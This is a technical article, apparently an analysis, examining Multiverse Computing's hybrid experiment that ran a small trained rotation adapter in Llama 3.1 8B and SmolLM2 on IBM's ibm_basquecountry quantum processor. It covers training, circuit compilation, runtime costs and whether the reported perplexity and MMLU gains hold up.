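The researchers also measured how the number of shots affects SmolLM2 with the input-sign rule. They again simulated the counts, using the adapters in 9 layers:

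| Shots per circuit | Perplexity | Increase over exact sizes (35.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 35.83 | 0.78 |
| 2,048 | 35.22 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 35.14 | 0.09 |
| 8,192 | 35.10 | 0.05 |
| 16,384 | 35.07 | 0.02 |

With 1,024 shots, the model scored 35.31, worse than without adapters. From 2,048 shots onwards, each doubling cut the increase roughly in half. This fits the formula for the squared error if random errors in both directions largely cancel and the remaining damage depends on their squares. The first doubling cut the increase by far more than half, perhaps because large errors disturb the model disproportionately. At the 8,192 shots used on the real processor, sampling erased about a fifth of the 0.26 points gained from these adapters.

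*Quantum tomography using state-preparation unitaries* (van Apeldoorn, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2022) shows that any method based on sampling alone needs at least four times as many shots to halve the error. Amplitude estimation can halve the error with only twice as many uses of the circuit, but it has to run the circuit and its inverse repeatedly before measuring. The resulting circuits are much longer, so more hardware errors can build up.

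## Training the adapter and choosing its place

Multiverse's researchers trained all 6,144 adapter parameters on classical computers and used the quantum processor only to apply the trained blocks. First author Borja Aizpurua Altuna states this in *Towards Intelligent Quantum Computers*, slides from a June 2026 workshop.

Some press coverage implied that the model was trained at least partly on a quantum computer. Live Science ran the headline "Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer", though the article correctly describes classical training. The French site Techno-Science.net, in *Ce que donne une IA sur puce quantique est spectaculaire* (2026), wrote of a model with "partial training" on a quantum computer. *You Only Measure Once* (2025) describes some methods that do use a quantum computer during training, to generate a model's parameters, and then run the finished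 model on ordinary machines. Multiverse instead trained on ordinary machines and used a quantum computer when running the finished model.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from what they should be. The researchers used a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

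The first part is the cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Reducing it therefore also reduces the perplexity on the training text.

The second part is for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the probabilities of a teacher model. The training text supplies only one correct token at each position. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including plausible alternatives that the text happens not to contain. The loss compares the two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

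$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's probability for token $t$ and $q_t$ is the student's. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Before the comparison, both models' scores are divided by a temperature of 1.5, which flattens the probabilities. If the teacher gave three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they would become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The less likely tokens then have more influence on the student.

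For SmolLM2, the teacher was the original model and the student was the compressed one with adapters, so distillation could help recover what compression had destroyed. Llama was not compressed, and the researchers do not name a teacher for it or mention a larger model that could have passed some of its knowledge to the adapter. The original SmolLM2 would be a strange choice, since it predicts text far worse than Llama does.

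The teacher was probably the unmodified Llama. *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues, 2024) describes training the same kind of adapter with distillation "from the original model". That adapter starts as the identity. If the Llama adapter did too, student and teacher were identical at first and the divergence between them was zero, its lowest possible value. Distillation could then only limit how far the adapted model moved from the original. Any improvement would have to come from the cross-entropy, and therefore from the training text.

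### Corpus and settings

The training text contained 2 billion tokens from public datasets. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, two collections of educational web pages, made up 38% and 20% of it. English Wikipedia made up 22%, or about 440 million tokens, and most of the rest was chat, instructions and mathematics. WikiText also consists of Wikipedia articles, so the choice of training text could explain some of the gain.

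In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) trained a different quantum module on a similar mix of data and checked that data for text from the WikiText-2 test set. Of the test set's 13-word sequences, 9.0% occurred in their full pool of Wikipedia articles, but none occurred in the part they trained on. That part had at most about 10 million tokens, so the result does not rule out overlap in a run with 2 billion. Still, the Llama adapter could hardly have memorised test passages, because its parameters take up only about 49 kilobytes in total, stored as 64-bit numbers.

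The researchers trained the Llama adapter on one pass through the corpus, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They call this length the model's native context, although Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Each training step used about 128 sequences, or 524,288 tokens, and the full pass took roughly 3,800 steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose gradually to its full value over the first 500 steps.

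The researchers trained the SmolLM2 adapters on three passes through the corpus, in sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ that then declined linearly. They do not say whether they used the same rate for Llama or name the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Anyone repeating the training would have to guess the Llama learning rate, the optimiser and the teacher.

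### Gradients without a quantum processor

Each step requires a gradient, the list of 6,144 derivatives that show how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. A classical computer obtains all of them in one backward pass, known as backpropagation. It applies the chain rule from the loss back through the later layers and the frozen value projection to the blocks. The Cayley transform has a simple derivative:

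$$dQ = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(I + Q)\; dK\, \left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)^{-1}$$

At the identity, where $K = 0$ and $Q = I$, this becomes $dQ = -dK$. Raising $K_{12}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the first two entries of a group from $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 - \varepsilon x_2,\; x_2 + \varepsilon x_1)$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to these two entries, the token contributes $g_2 x_1 - g_1 x_2$ to the loss's derivative with respect to $K_{12}$.

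The input-sign rule multiplies each entry's derivative by +1 where the rotation kept the entry's sign and by −1 where the rotation reversed it. In the earlier example, the rotation turned a first entry of 1 into −0.4, and the rule changed it to +0.4. Rotating slightly further would make the rotation's result more negative but the adapter's output more positive. Training with the −1 factor accounts for this difference.

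None of this requires a quantum processor, because multiplying four numbers by a 4 × 4 matrix takes 16 multiplications. The classical result is also exact, whereas the quantum processor can only estimate it from measurement counts.

Backpropagation does not carry over directly to quantum hardware. As *Fewer Parameters, Longer Runtimes* (2026) explains, it relies on intermediate results, and it is unclear how a quantum computation could store and reuse them. Researchers who train circuits on hardware often use the parameter-shift rule instead. It applies to gates of the form $e^{-i\theta P/2}$ with $P^2 = I$, as *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) explains. The processor runs the circuit once with the angle $\theta$ increased by a quarter turn and once with it reduced by the same amount. Let $f$ be the average of a measured quantity, and $f_+$ and $f_-$ its values in the two runs. The derivative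 is half their difference:

$$f'(\theta) = \frac{f_+ - f_-}{2}$$

The formula is exact, although it resembles an approximation from two nearby points. For example, if $f(\theta) = \cos\theta$, it gives the correct derivative, $-\sin\theta$. In practice, $f_+$ and $f_-$ come from a limited number of shots, so the result has sampling error.

The rule needs $2N$ runs per gradient for a circuit with $N$ parameters, as *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits* (2026) points out, and each run takes many shots. A block in the Llama adapter could be written as six gates of the required form, which makes 12 shifted circuits per block and 12,288 per token. A training step with 524,288 tokens would need about 6.4 billion circuits.

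For an ideal circuit, classical training gives the same gradients as the parameter-shift rule. *SQUARE* (2026), which attaches small simulated quantum circuits to a frozen language model, compared the two methods in 20 random cases and found that the gradients differed by at most $1.1 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. *How Can Quantum Deep Learning Improve Large Language Models?* (2025) describes training a quantum adapter with the parameter-shift rule, but the only equipment it lists is a PC with a graphics card.

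Gradients from hardware can still be useful. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) mentions losses for which no classical method is known, and training that adapts a circuit to the errors of a particular device. The second use could apply to Multiverse's adapter, because the researchers trained it on the exact formula, so its blocks were not trained to compensate for the processor's errors.

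The only direct test among these works found no benefit from training on quantum hardware. *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (2026) ran two of its 20 training epochs on an IBM processor and compared the results with training entirely on a simulator. Accuracy rose by 3.11 percentage points in one setting, or about two test images, and fell by 1.78 points in another, or about one image. With so few images, the test could not have detected a small benefit. The paper recommends training on a simulator and saving the hardware for inference.

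### Choosing the layer

The researchers developed a score to rank the 210 projections of SmolLM2 as places for an adapter. It favours projections whose weights suit the block structure and those where the loss responds strongly to the adapter at the start of training. It also depends on the size of the projection and penalises layers near either end of the model. The researchers do not say how they weighted these criteria. Value projections in layers 1 to 16 ranked near the top, along with gate and up projections.

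For Llama, they profiled about 10 to 15 candidate layers by removing blocks and randomising weights. Amoussou and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer language model, skipping one layer at a time. Skipping the first layer raised the WikiText perplexity by 84.97 from a baseline of 8.81, and skipping the second raised it by 5.06. Skipping any one of the layers numbered 10 to 17 raised it by only 0.03 to 0.14. Such tests identify layers that can be disturbed with little harm, but not layers where an adapter would improve the model.

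The researchers also tried adapters at several of the Llama sites. Some made WikiText perplexity worse, and a few improved it, including the one at the value projection in the 7th layer. The worse results are surprising because an adapter can begin as the identity, and training could have left it there. Perhaps the changes that helped on the training corpus hurt on WikiText. The researchers do not give the perplexities for the other sites, so readers cannot tell how typical the 1.4% gain was.

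### Selection on the reported benchmark

Choosing the layer with the best WikiText perplexity and then reporting that same perplexity tends to exaggerate the gain. If 12 adapters had no real effect and their results differed only by chance, the best would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.9%, that would produce an apparent gain of 1.4%.

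The real spread from the choice of test text is probably smaller. When Amoussou and colleagues replaced one layer of Qwen3 with their quantum module, the perplexity was 0.939 times the original, with a 95% interval from 0.936 to 0.943, which implies a standard error of about 0.2%. If the same held for the Llama adapters, picking the best of 12 would account for about 0.3 percentage points of the reported gain, or a fifth of it. Differences between training runs would add to the spread, but the researchers report only one perplexity for the Llama adapter, with no range over repeated runs.

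A layer might also suit WikiText better than other kinds of text. The usual safeguard is to choose the layer on one dataset and report the result on another. Multiverse's researchers describe no separate selection set for Llama. Amoussou and colleagues, who also chose layers on the WikiText-2 test set, warn that this can favour the modified models and use C4, a collection of general web text, as an independent check:

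| Layers replaced in Qwen3 | Perplexity change on WikiText-2 | Perplexity change on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.1% | −4.7% |
| 2 | −4.9% | −4.2% |
| 4 | −4.1% | −2.7% |
| 8 | +0.9% | 0.0% |

All three improvements were smaller on C4, but most of each remained. Selection may not explain the difference, since the training mix also contained Wikipedia. With eight layers replaced, the modified model did slightly worse on WikiText-2 and about the same on C4, which is the opposite of what selection would produce.

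Multiverse's version with 192 adapters is further evidence that the improvement does not come entirely from choosing favourable sites. It covered nearly every projection in Llama, which left little room for such choices, and it improved WikiText perplexity more than the single adapter did.

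## How the classical computer and the IBM processor share the work

During text generation, a classical computer runs all of Llama except the adapter. For every token, it stops in the middle of one layer, sends circuits to the quantum processor and waits for the results. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one complete run took about 264 minutes.

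The quantum processor ran only the adapter, although it took part from the first token to the last. Some descriptions of the experiment give it a larger role. Live Science wrote that a hybrid system containing both the adapter and the original model's parameters ran on IBM's machine, and Multiverse Computing describes the inference as "end-to-end on QPU" (quantum processing unit).

### One token from start to finish

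One question the researchers ran on the hardware was "Which of the jovian planets have rings?" Suppose the model has reached the token "rings". The classical computer looks up the token's vector of 4,096 numbers, runs it through the layers before the adapter, and then computes the query and key in the adapter's layer in the usual way.

To compute the value, the classical computer builds circuits that load each of the 1,024 groups of four numbers into a pair of qubits and apply the trained blocks. It sends these circuits to IBM, where the quantum processor runs each one 8,192 times and returns the readings. The classical computer uses the readings and the stored lengths and signs to reconstruct 4,096 numbers, then multiplies them by the frozen value projection.

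The classical computer then finishes the attention calculation, runs the feed-forward part and the remaining layers, turns the last activation into probabilities and picks the next token.

The blocks stay the same throughout, but the circuits load different numbers for each token, so each token needs new circuits. The circuit's initial state holds the activation, while the trained parameters determine the gate that acts on it. The Live Science article is unclear about this distinction because it quotes Aizpurua as saying that the first step is to encode "[the parameters]" in the quantum computer. The site added the words in brackets.

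Each token has to go through the quantum processor only once, because the model can cache the resulting value vector. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat the circuits for all earlier tokens every time it generated a new one.

### The processor in San Sebastián

The processor, ibm_basquecountry, is in San Sebastián, where Multiverse Computing has its headquarters. IBM and the Basque Government inaugurated the system on 14 October 2025 as the first IBM Quantum System Two in Europe and the second outside the United States (IBM, 2025). A System Two can hold several processors, but this one has a single Heron chip with 156 superconducting qubits.

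The chip is a Heron r2, a design from July 2024. IBM's *Processor types* lists two newer ones from 2025, Heron r3 and the 120-qubit Nighthawk.

Heron's qubits form a heavy-hexagonal lattice, with one qubit at each corner of a hexagon and one on each side. A corner qubit has three neighbours and a side qubit has two (*Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors*, 2025). A two-qubit gate works only between neighbours (*Quantum computing with Qiskit*, 2024).

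The chip's qubit count is a poor guide to how large a computation it can handle. Hernández, Aseguinolaza and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Benchmarking of GHZ-State Generation in Quantum Processors via Cloud Services*, tested nine processors, including ibm_basquecountry, by entangling as many qubits as possible in a single state. The largest state that passed their test on ibm_basquecountry had 24 qubits. Multiverse's circuits avoid this limit because they never entangle more than two qubits.

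### Compiling a block

A quantum processor can carry out only a few types of gate directly, so software has to rewrite every circuit in terms of these native gates. For the adapter, three types matter:

- SX is the square root of a bit flip. Applying it twice turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- RZ changes the relative phase of a qubit's two amplitudes by a chosen angle. It takes no time, because the control software only has to adjust the pulses that follow.
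- CZ acts on two neighbouring qubits and reverses the sign of the amplitude for the reading 11.

Loading one group and applying its block takes 12 SX, 9 RZ and 3 CZ gates. The circuit has a depth of 19, meaning that it takes 19 successive steps if gates on different qubits can run at the same time. The synthesis is exact, so on a processor without errors the compiled circuit would apply the trained matrix with no approximation.

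The three CZ gates match what theory predicts. Vatan and Williams (2004), in *Optimal Quantum Circuits for General Two-Qubit Gates*, showed that any 4 × 4 rotation with real entries needs at most two CNOT gates. Loading four arbitrary real numbers takes one more, for a total of three. Each CNOT uses one CZ, with a Hadamard gate before and after it on one of the qubits. The Cayley transform keeps the rotation within the two-CNOT limit because it produces only rotations, whereas a real matrix that includes a reflection can need three CNOTs.

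In principle, one CZ would be enough for the whole circuit. The processor always starts from the same state, so a circuit could load the rotated vector $Qx$ directly instead of loading $x$ and then rotating it. But the classical computer would first have to calculate $Qx$, and the quantum processor would only return the result of that calculation.

The gates take about half a microsecond in total. Hernández and colleagues list 32 nanoseconds for a single-qubit gate on this processor and 68 for a CZ, so the three CZ gates take 204 nanoseconds and the 12 SX gates add between 192 and 384, depending on how many run at the same time. Aizpurua and colleagues give coherence times, which indicate how long a qubit retains its state, of 252 and 182 microseconds for two kinds of decay. The gates take about 0.3% of the shorter coherence time.

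### Packing 64 pairs into one circuit

A circuit for one group uses two qubits and leaves the other 154 idle. Heron runs operations on separate qubits in parallel wherever it can, so the researchers combine many small circuits into one packed circuit. Their software searches the lattice for pairs of neighbouring qubits that do not overlap and finds up to 64 of them. The 1,024 groups of a token then need

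$$1{,}024 / 64 = 16$$

packed circuits.

The 64 pairs use 128 of the 156 qubits, and a better search could not find more. The lattice has eight rows of 16 qubits, plus 28 qubits that link the rows. Pairing neighboring qubits within each row gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. Every connection joins a corner qubit to a side qubit, so each pair uses one corner. There are only 64 corners, counting the positions along the edge that would be corners in a larger lattice.

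No gate connects one pair of qubits to another, so a packed circuit is equivalent to 64 two-qubit computers running side by side. A two-qubit processor could produce the same results by running the small circuits one after another. Each shot returns 128 bits, which the classical computer splits into 64 two-bit readings and counts separately for each pair. For one token, the processor returns 16 × 8,192 × 128 bits, or about 2 megabytes, and the classical computer reconstructs 4,096 numbers from them.

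A packed circuit has a depth of 23 and contains 904 SX, 916 RZ and 192 CZ gates. The CZ gates number three for each of the 64 qubit pairs. The SX and RZ gates each average about 14 per pair, more than the 12 and 9 in the single circuit, presumably because different inputs and blocks compile to slightly different sequences. The packed circuit also has 128 reset operations, one per qubit. A reset on Heron measures the qubit and flips it if the result is 1, so that it starts from 0.

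### Reserving the processor

Users send circuits to IBM's processors over the internet through the Qiskit Runtime service. Normally, each job waits in a queue with other users' jobs. Waiting this way would make text generation very slow, because the circuits for each new token depend on the token the model has just chosen, so the program can't submit them in advance.

The researchers therefore run each answer inside a session, which reserves the processor for one user. IBM's *Run jobs in a session* recommends sessions for algorithms that frequently exchange data between classical and quantum machines. The service suspends a session if no new job arrives within 60 seconds, so the classical computer has that long to finish one token and prepare the circuits for the next. A session can last up to eight hours by default, but the researchers set the limit at 90 minutes and raised it for the longer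 Llama run.

Aizpurua and colleagues write that a single session also "preserves qubit calibration throughout inference". This is true of the calibration settings, since IBM's *Execution modes FAQs* states that calibrations never interrupt a session and that users cannot request one. However, the qubits can drift from those settings over several hours, and the researchers do not report whether the results became less accurate towards the end.

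### Where the 264 minutes went

The researchers timed the hardware at three scales with Llama and reported an upper limit for a run with SmolLM2, the smaller model:

| Run | Circuits | Reported time | Time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of four | 1 | 4 s | 4 s |
| First token, all 1,024 groups | 16 | 3 min 6 s | 11.6 s |
| Full Llama sequence | 1,328 | about 264 min | 11.9 s |
| SmolLM2 answer | 387 | under 90 min | under 14 s |

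At 16 circuits per token, 1,328 circuits correspond to 83 token positions. The total number of shots was

$$1{,}328 \times 8{,}192 = 10{,}878{,}976,$$

or about 10.9 million. The 83 positions include the question and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The answer was therefore shorter than 83 tokens, though the researchers do not give its length.

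The 4 seconds for a single circuit are close to what IBM's formula predicts. According to IBM's *Workload usage*, a job has a fixed overhead of about 2 seconds, and most processors wait 250 microseconds between shots. For 8,192 shots, the waiting adds up to 2.05 seconds. Running the gates adds only about 4 milliseconds.

A packed circuit should take about as long as a single one, because all 64 pairs run at the same time. If the researchers sent the 16 circuits of the first token as separate jobs, the formula gives about 65 seconds, but the actual time was 186 seconds. The researchers do not explain the other two minutes, which may have been spent compiling the circuits, transferring data and loading the larger circuits into the control electronics.

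Some of this time may be avoidable. Hernández and colleagues compiled a circuit once and then changed only its rotation angles between measurements. This might work here too, because Aizpurua and colleagues say their blocks share one circuit layout with different RZ angles. The uneven gate counts suggest that they compiled each circuit separately. They could also have sent the circuits for all the prompt tokens together, since those tokens are known from the start and the layers before the adapter don't need quantum results.

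For the whole Llama run, the shots and the waits between them took about 45 minutes. The gates were active for only about 5 seconds of the 264 minutes. IBM counts the entire session as usage, including time when the processor is idle.

A newer processor would shorten the 45 minutes, but not the other three and a half hours of the Llama run unless the researchers also reduced the overhead. IBM lists its Heron machines at about 3.8 kHz, which fits a wait of roughly 250 microseconds per shot. The Nighthawk processor ibm_phoenix, released in September 2026, resets its qubits much faster and is listed at about 110 kHz. With 120 qubits, it can hold at most 60 pairs, so each token would need 18 circuits instead of 16, but all the shots for 83 tokens would still take less than two minutes.

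### The quantum share of the arithmetic

At 16 multiplications per block, the whole adapter takes 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 per token. The rest of the model takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or about 8 billion. The share of the arithmetic that the quantum processor takes over is therefore

$$\frac{16{,}384}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000002,$$

or about two in a million. The frozen value projection that follows the adapter takes 4.2 million multiplications, 256 times as many as the adapter.

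Giving the quantum processor even this small share does not reduce the classical computer's work. For each group, the classical computer first has to square four numbers, take a square root and do four divisions. After the quantum processor runs, it divides four counts by the number of shots, takes four square roots and multiplies the results by the group's length. That makes 21 operations, compared with 16 multiplications (and 12 additions) for applying the block directly. The classical computer also has to calculate the gate angles and compile the circuits.

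The classical computer does most of the arithmetic in a small share of the time. A modern graphics card can do the 8 billion classical multiplications for a token in a fraction of a second, while the adapter step takes about three minutes.

The time also explains why the hardware runs used only one adapter. The version of Llama with 192 adapters would need 192 × 16 = 3,072 packed circuits per token, which would take about ten hours at the speed of the actual run.

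### The SmolLM2 run

The researchers had also used quantum hardware to generate answers with the compressed SmolLM2. Its activations have 576 entries, or 144 groups of four. Each circuit has 64 pairs and handles one group per pair, so each token needs three circuits, two full and one with the remaining 16 groups. A response of 129 tokens took 387 circuits and finished within the 90-minute session.

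The paper gives four examples of the hybrid model's answers on the hardware. For 9 × 6, it answered "9 times 6 is 54", while the compressed model without an adapter had written "6 × 6 = 36". The hybrid model also solved 2 + 2 and 2 + 9. When asked for the largest organ, it answered "The liver", which the researchers mark as correct, although the largest organ is the skin and the liver is only the largest internal one.

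One figure in the paper instead shows 72 qubit pairs per circuit and two circuits per token, which would give 258 circuits for 129 tokens rather than 387. Those circuits would not fit on either processor the researchers used, because 72 pairs need 144 qubits. The older ibm_strasbourg has 127 qubits, and the lattice of ibm_basquecountry has room for only 64 pairs. The same figure gives a depth of 5 to 8 for a two-qubit circuit with 24 gates, but two qubits can take part in at most two gates per step, so the circuit needs a depth of at least 12.

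The 144 blocks per token also show that the hardware run used a single adapter. Most of the perplexity results for SmolLM2 come from simulations with 210 adapters, which have about 31,600 blocks in total. Even with perfect packing, these blocks would need 494 circuits per token. At 12 seconds per circuit, a 129-token response would take almost nine days.

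## What the adapter changed in Llama 3.1 8B

The three larger versions that the researchers tested improved Llama's WikiText perplexity more than the small adapter did:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Added parameters | WikiText perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 8.877 | – |
| 4 × 4 rotations, one projection | 6,144 | 8.752 | 1.41% |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 rotation with the input-sign rule, one projection | 8,386,560 | 8.618 | 2.92% |
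| Unconstrained 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, one projection | 16,777,216 | 8.585 | 3.29% |
| 4 × 4 rotations, 192 projections | 1,179,648 (derived) | 8.393 | 5.45% |

The paper reports a 1.43% drop for the small adapter. The drop of 0.125 is 1.41% of the base value and 1.43% of the new one, so the researchers may have divided by the new value by mistake. For the three larger versions, they divided by the base value.

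The single large rotation has 1,365 times as many parameters as the small adapter but improved perplexity only about twice as much. Spreading 192 small adapters over the whole model worked better, with about a seventh of the large rotation's parameters, but improved perplexity only about four times as much as one small adapter.

### Which results came from the quantum processor

The researchers calculated all of these perplexities by simulating the adapter on classical computers instead of running it on the quantum processor, because they considered computing perplexity for a large dataset on quantum hardware "prohibitively costly". The figure of 8.752 assumes no noise. Adding simulated hardware errors raised it to 8.759.

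A rough estimate supports the researchers' claim about processing time. The WikiText test set has about 245,000 words and punctuation marks. Even if each were a single token, the processor would need about a year and a half to run 16 packed circuits per token at about 11.9 seconds per circuit.

The researchers' caption for the results table is misleading. They write that all the results "use the ibm_basquecountry backend", but the table includes the unconstrained matrix, which no quantum processor can apply as a gate because it does not preserve the length of vectors.

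A classical simulation produced the 1.4% improvement in perplexity, and the quantum processor generated answers to individual questions. Multiverse Computing's announcement is also misleading about this. The company writes that perplexity improved by 1.4% "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU", which most readers would take to mean that it measured the improvement on the quantum processor.

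The hardware runs were also too short to confirm the improvement. For Multiverse's quantum module in Qwen3, the standard error over the full test set was about 0.2%. The error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of text, so with the same variation it would be about 11% over the 83 token positions of the long Llama run. The Llama adapter changes the model less, so its effect may vary less from word to word, but even with a quarter of the variation, the error would be almost twice the reported gain.

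In a later product announcement, *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* (September 2026), Multiverse Computing says that a hybrid version of Qwen3-30B-A3B generated some of the training data for its coding model. Quantum modules replaced 8 of Qwen3's 48 layers. Here too, some circuits ran on the IBM processor and others on a classical simulation of its errors, but the company does not say how many ran on each.

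### Two corrected answers

The company's evidence that the adapter improves answers is mainly two questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The original Llama answered both incorrectly, and the adapted model answered both correctly on the quantum processor.

One question asks which jovian planets have rings. The original model chose Saturn, and the adapted model chose "all of the above", which is correct because Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune have rings too. The other asks about the effect of gene flow between populations. The original model chose disruption of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, and the adapted model chose an increase in genetic homogeneity, which is the expected answer because exchanging genes makes populations more alike. The original model's answer has some basis, though, because Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium assumes no gene flow.

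A small change in a model can flip its answer when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the original model gives the wrong option a probability of 0.48 and the correct one 0.46. If it always picks the most likely option, it will get the question wrong every time, but shifting 0.02 from the wrong option to the correct one would make it choose correctly.

Repeated sampling can reveal a near tie. If the model in this example sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it would be right about 46% of the time before the change and 48% after. The researchers therefore sampled 20 answers to each question at each of three temperatures. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more likely. Multiverse Computing reports that the wins "remained consistent" across temperatures and were not due to one lucky generation.

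Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the typical error is 11 percentage points. Even a score of 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 86%.

Two questions, three temperatures and 20 samples make 120 runs with the adapter. At 264 minutes each, they would occupy the quantum processor for

$$120 \times 264 \text{ minutes} = 528 \text{ hours},$$

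or 22 days without a break. The researchers could have saved time by processing each question once and reusing the cached results for all 60 samples. If each answer took 20 tokens, the answers alone would then need 38,400 packed circuits and a little over five days.

The researchers probably used a classical computer for most or all of these samples, since it can simulate the adapter in a tiny fraction of the time quantum hardware would take, though either is possible in principle. If so, the consistent wins come from the trained rotations and do not depend on quantum hardware. Borja Aizpurua described the change differently to Live Science: "you add something quantum and suddenly it answers correctly".

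The two hardware answers are still useful evidence that the system worked. If errors on the processor had badly distorted the adapter's output, the model might have returned to its original answers or produced nonsense. But two questions are too few to show how often the hardware version agrees with the simulation.

### The full MMLU benchmark

The adapter made almost no difference to Llama's overall MMLU score. The two versions scored 69.5% and 69.3%, a gap of about 28 questions out of 14,042.

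If the two versions had answered separate random samples of questions, each score would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.39 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the difference between them would have one of about 0.55 points. The observed gap of 0.2 points is well within that.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both versions answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, so that questions that are easy for both or hard for both do not add noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, reduced the standard error of a typical difference between models from 6% to 4%. Averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to 1–2%.

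The Llama comparison depends only on the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If there are $m$ such questions and each is equally likely to favour either version, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{m}$ questions. A gap of 28 questions would be two standard errors if $m$ were 196, which is 1.4% of the benchmark. If $m$ were larger, the gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

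Many answers can change even when the overall score hardly moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves. Accuracy usually differed by 2% or less, but often 5% or more of the answers switched between right and wrong. Adding Multiverse's single adapter is a much smaller change than compressing a whole model, so it probably affects fewer answers.

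Still, the two examples are easy to explain without any general improvement. MMLU has 152 astronomy questions and 144 in college biology. If only 2% of the answers switched between right and wrong, about six would switch in these two subjects, roughly three to right and three to wrong. Anyone looking for either improvements or new errors would probably find some. Sampling the two chosen questions repeatedly doesn't show whether answers to the other 14,040 improved.

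The version with 192 adapters is a clearer example of lower perplexity without better answers. It had the lowest perplexity of all the versions but did worse than the unmodified Llama on reasoning benchmarks. An adapter that makes a model better at continuing articles can apparently weaken its other abilities.

### Adaptation to Wikipedia-like text

A simple explanation for this pattern is that the adapter taught Llama to expect text that resembles Wikipedia. WikiText contains polished encyclopedic prose because it uses only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", 28,595 in total, and omits sections that consisted mainly of lists (*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, 2016).

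Wikipedia supplied 22% of the training text, and another 2% came from SQuAD and BoolQ, two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. Even without memorising any articles, the adapter could slightly raise the probability of features that many of them share, such as dates, full names and a formal style.

Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct also had room to improve on this kind of text. Meta tuned it to follow instructions and hold conversations, which often makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary documents. Training on 2 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and articles, could undo part of that effect. In that case, the adapter would improve predictions for many kinds of documents, not only Wikipedia articles.

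Several results fit one or both versions of this explanation. WikiText perplexity improved while MMLU scores stayed almost the same. Adding more adapters improved perplexity further but made reasoning worse. The gains from 192 adapters also overlapped heavily, as they would if many parts of the model could learn the same change in style.

Other results suggest that adaptation to Wikipedia text doesn't fully explain the improvement. Most of the gain from Multiverse's quantum module in Qwen3 carried over from WikiText to C4, a dataset of general web text. But that module's training mix also included a lot of web text, so the C4 result could still reflect adaptation to ordinary documents.

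The compressed SmolLM2 also improved on fiction. With full-size rotations in front of 210 projections, its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test based on passages from novels, fell from 272.18 to 46.20. Before compression, SmolLM2 had scored 25.42. The adapters were repairing damage caused by compression, and Llama had no such damage.

The deciding control would be to train the same adapter again with all Wikipedia-based text removed and replaced by an equal amount of other text. The researchers would keep the layer, the settings and the number of tokens unchanged and test both adapters on WikiText and on documents unrelated to Wikipedia:

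- If the WikiText gain disappeared, the original improvement came from adaptation to Wikipedia.
- If both adapters improved all kinds of documents about equally, Wikipedia was not essential, and the adapter had learned something more general about written text.

This would not require a quantum processor. Training one adapter on 2 billion tokens should take a few days on a single high-end graphics card. Testing the existing adapter on novels, news and computer code would take even less computing, but could not separate the effect of Wikipedia from that of the other training text.

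### The claim to be first

Multiverse Computing says the experiment was the first to run a quantum-circuit component inside a widely used language model on real quantum hardware while the model generated text. The researchers, quoted by Live Science, are more cautious, saying that "to our knowledge" it is the first "end-to-end quantum enhancement" of a widely deployed, production-scale model on superconducting hardware.

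An earlier project by the American quantum computing company IonQ does not conflict with either claim. In *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Kim, Mei and colleagues (2025) attached a quantum circuit to a frozen model with about 110 million parameters. The combined system classified sentences as positive or negative and did not generate text. Its best version reached 92.70% accuracy, compared with 91.44% for the best ordinary neural network used in place of the circuit. The researchers simulated all the circuits and left tests on physical hardware for later.

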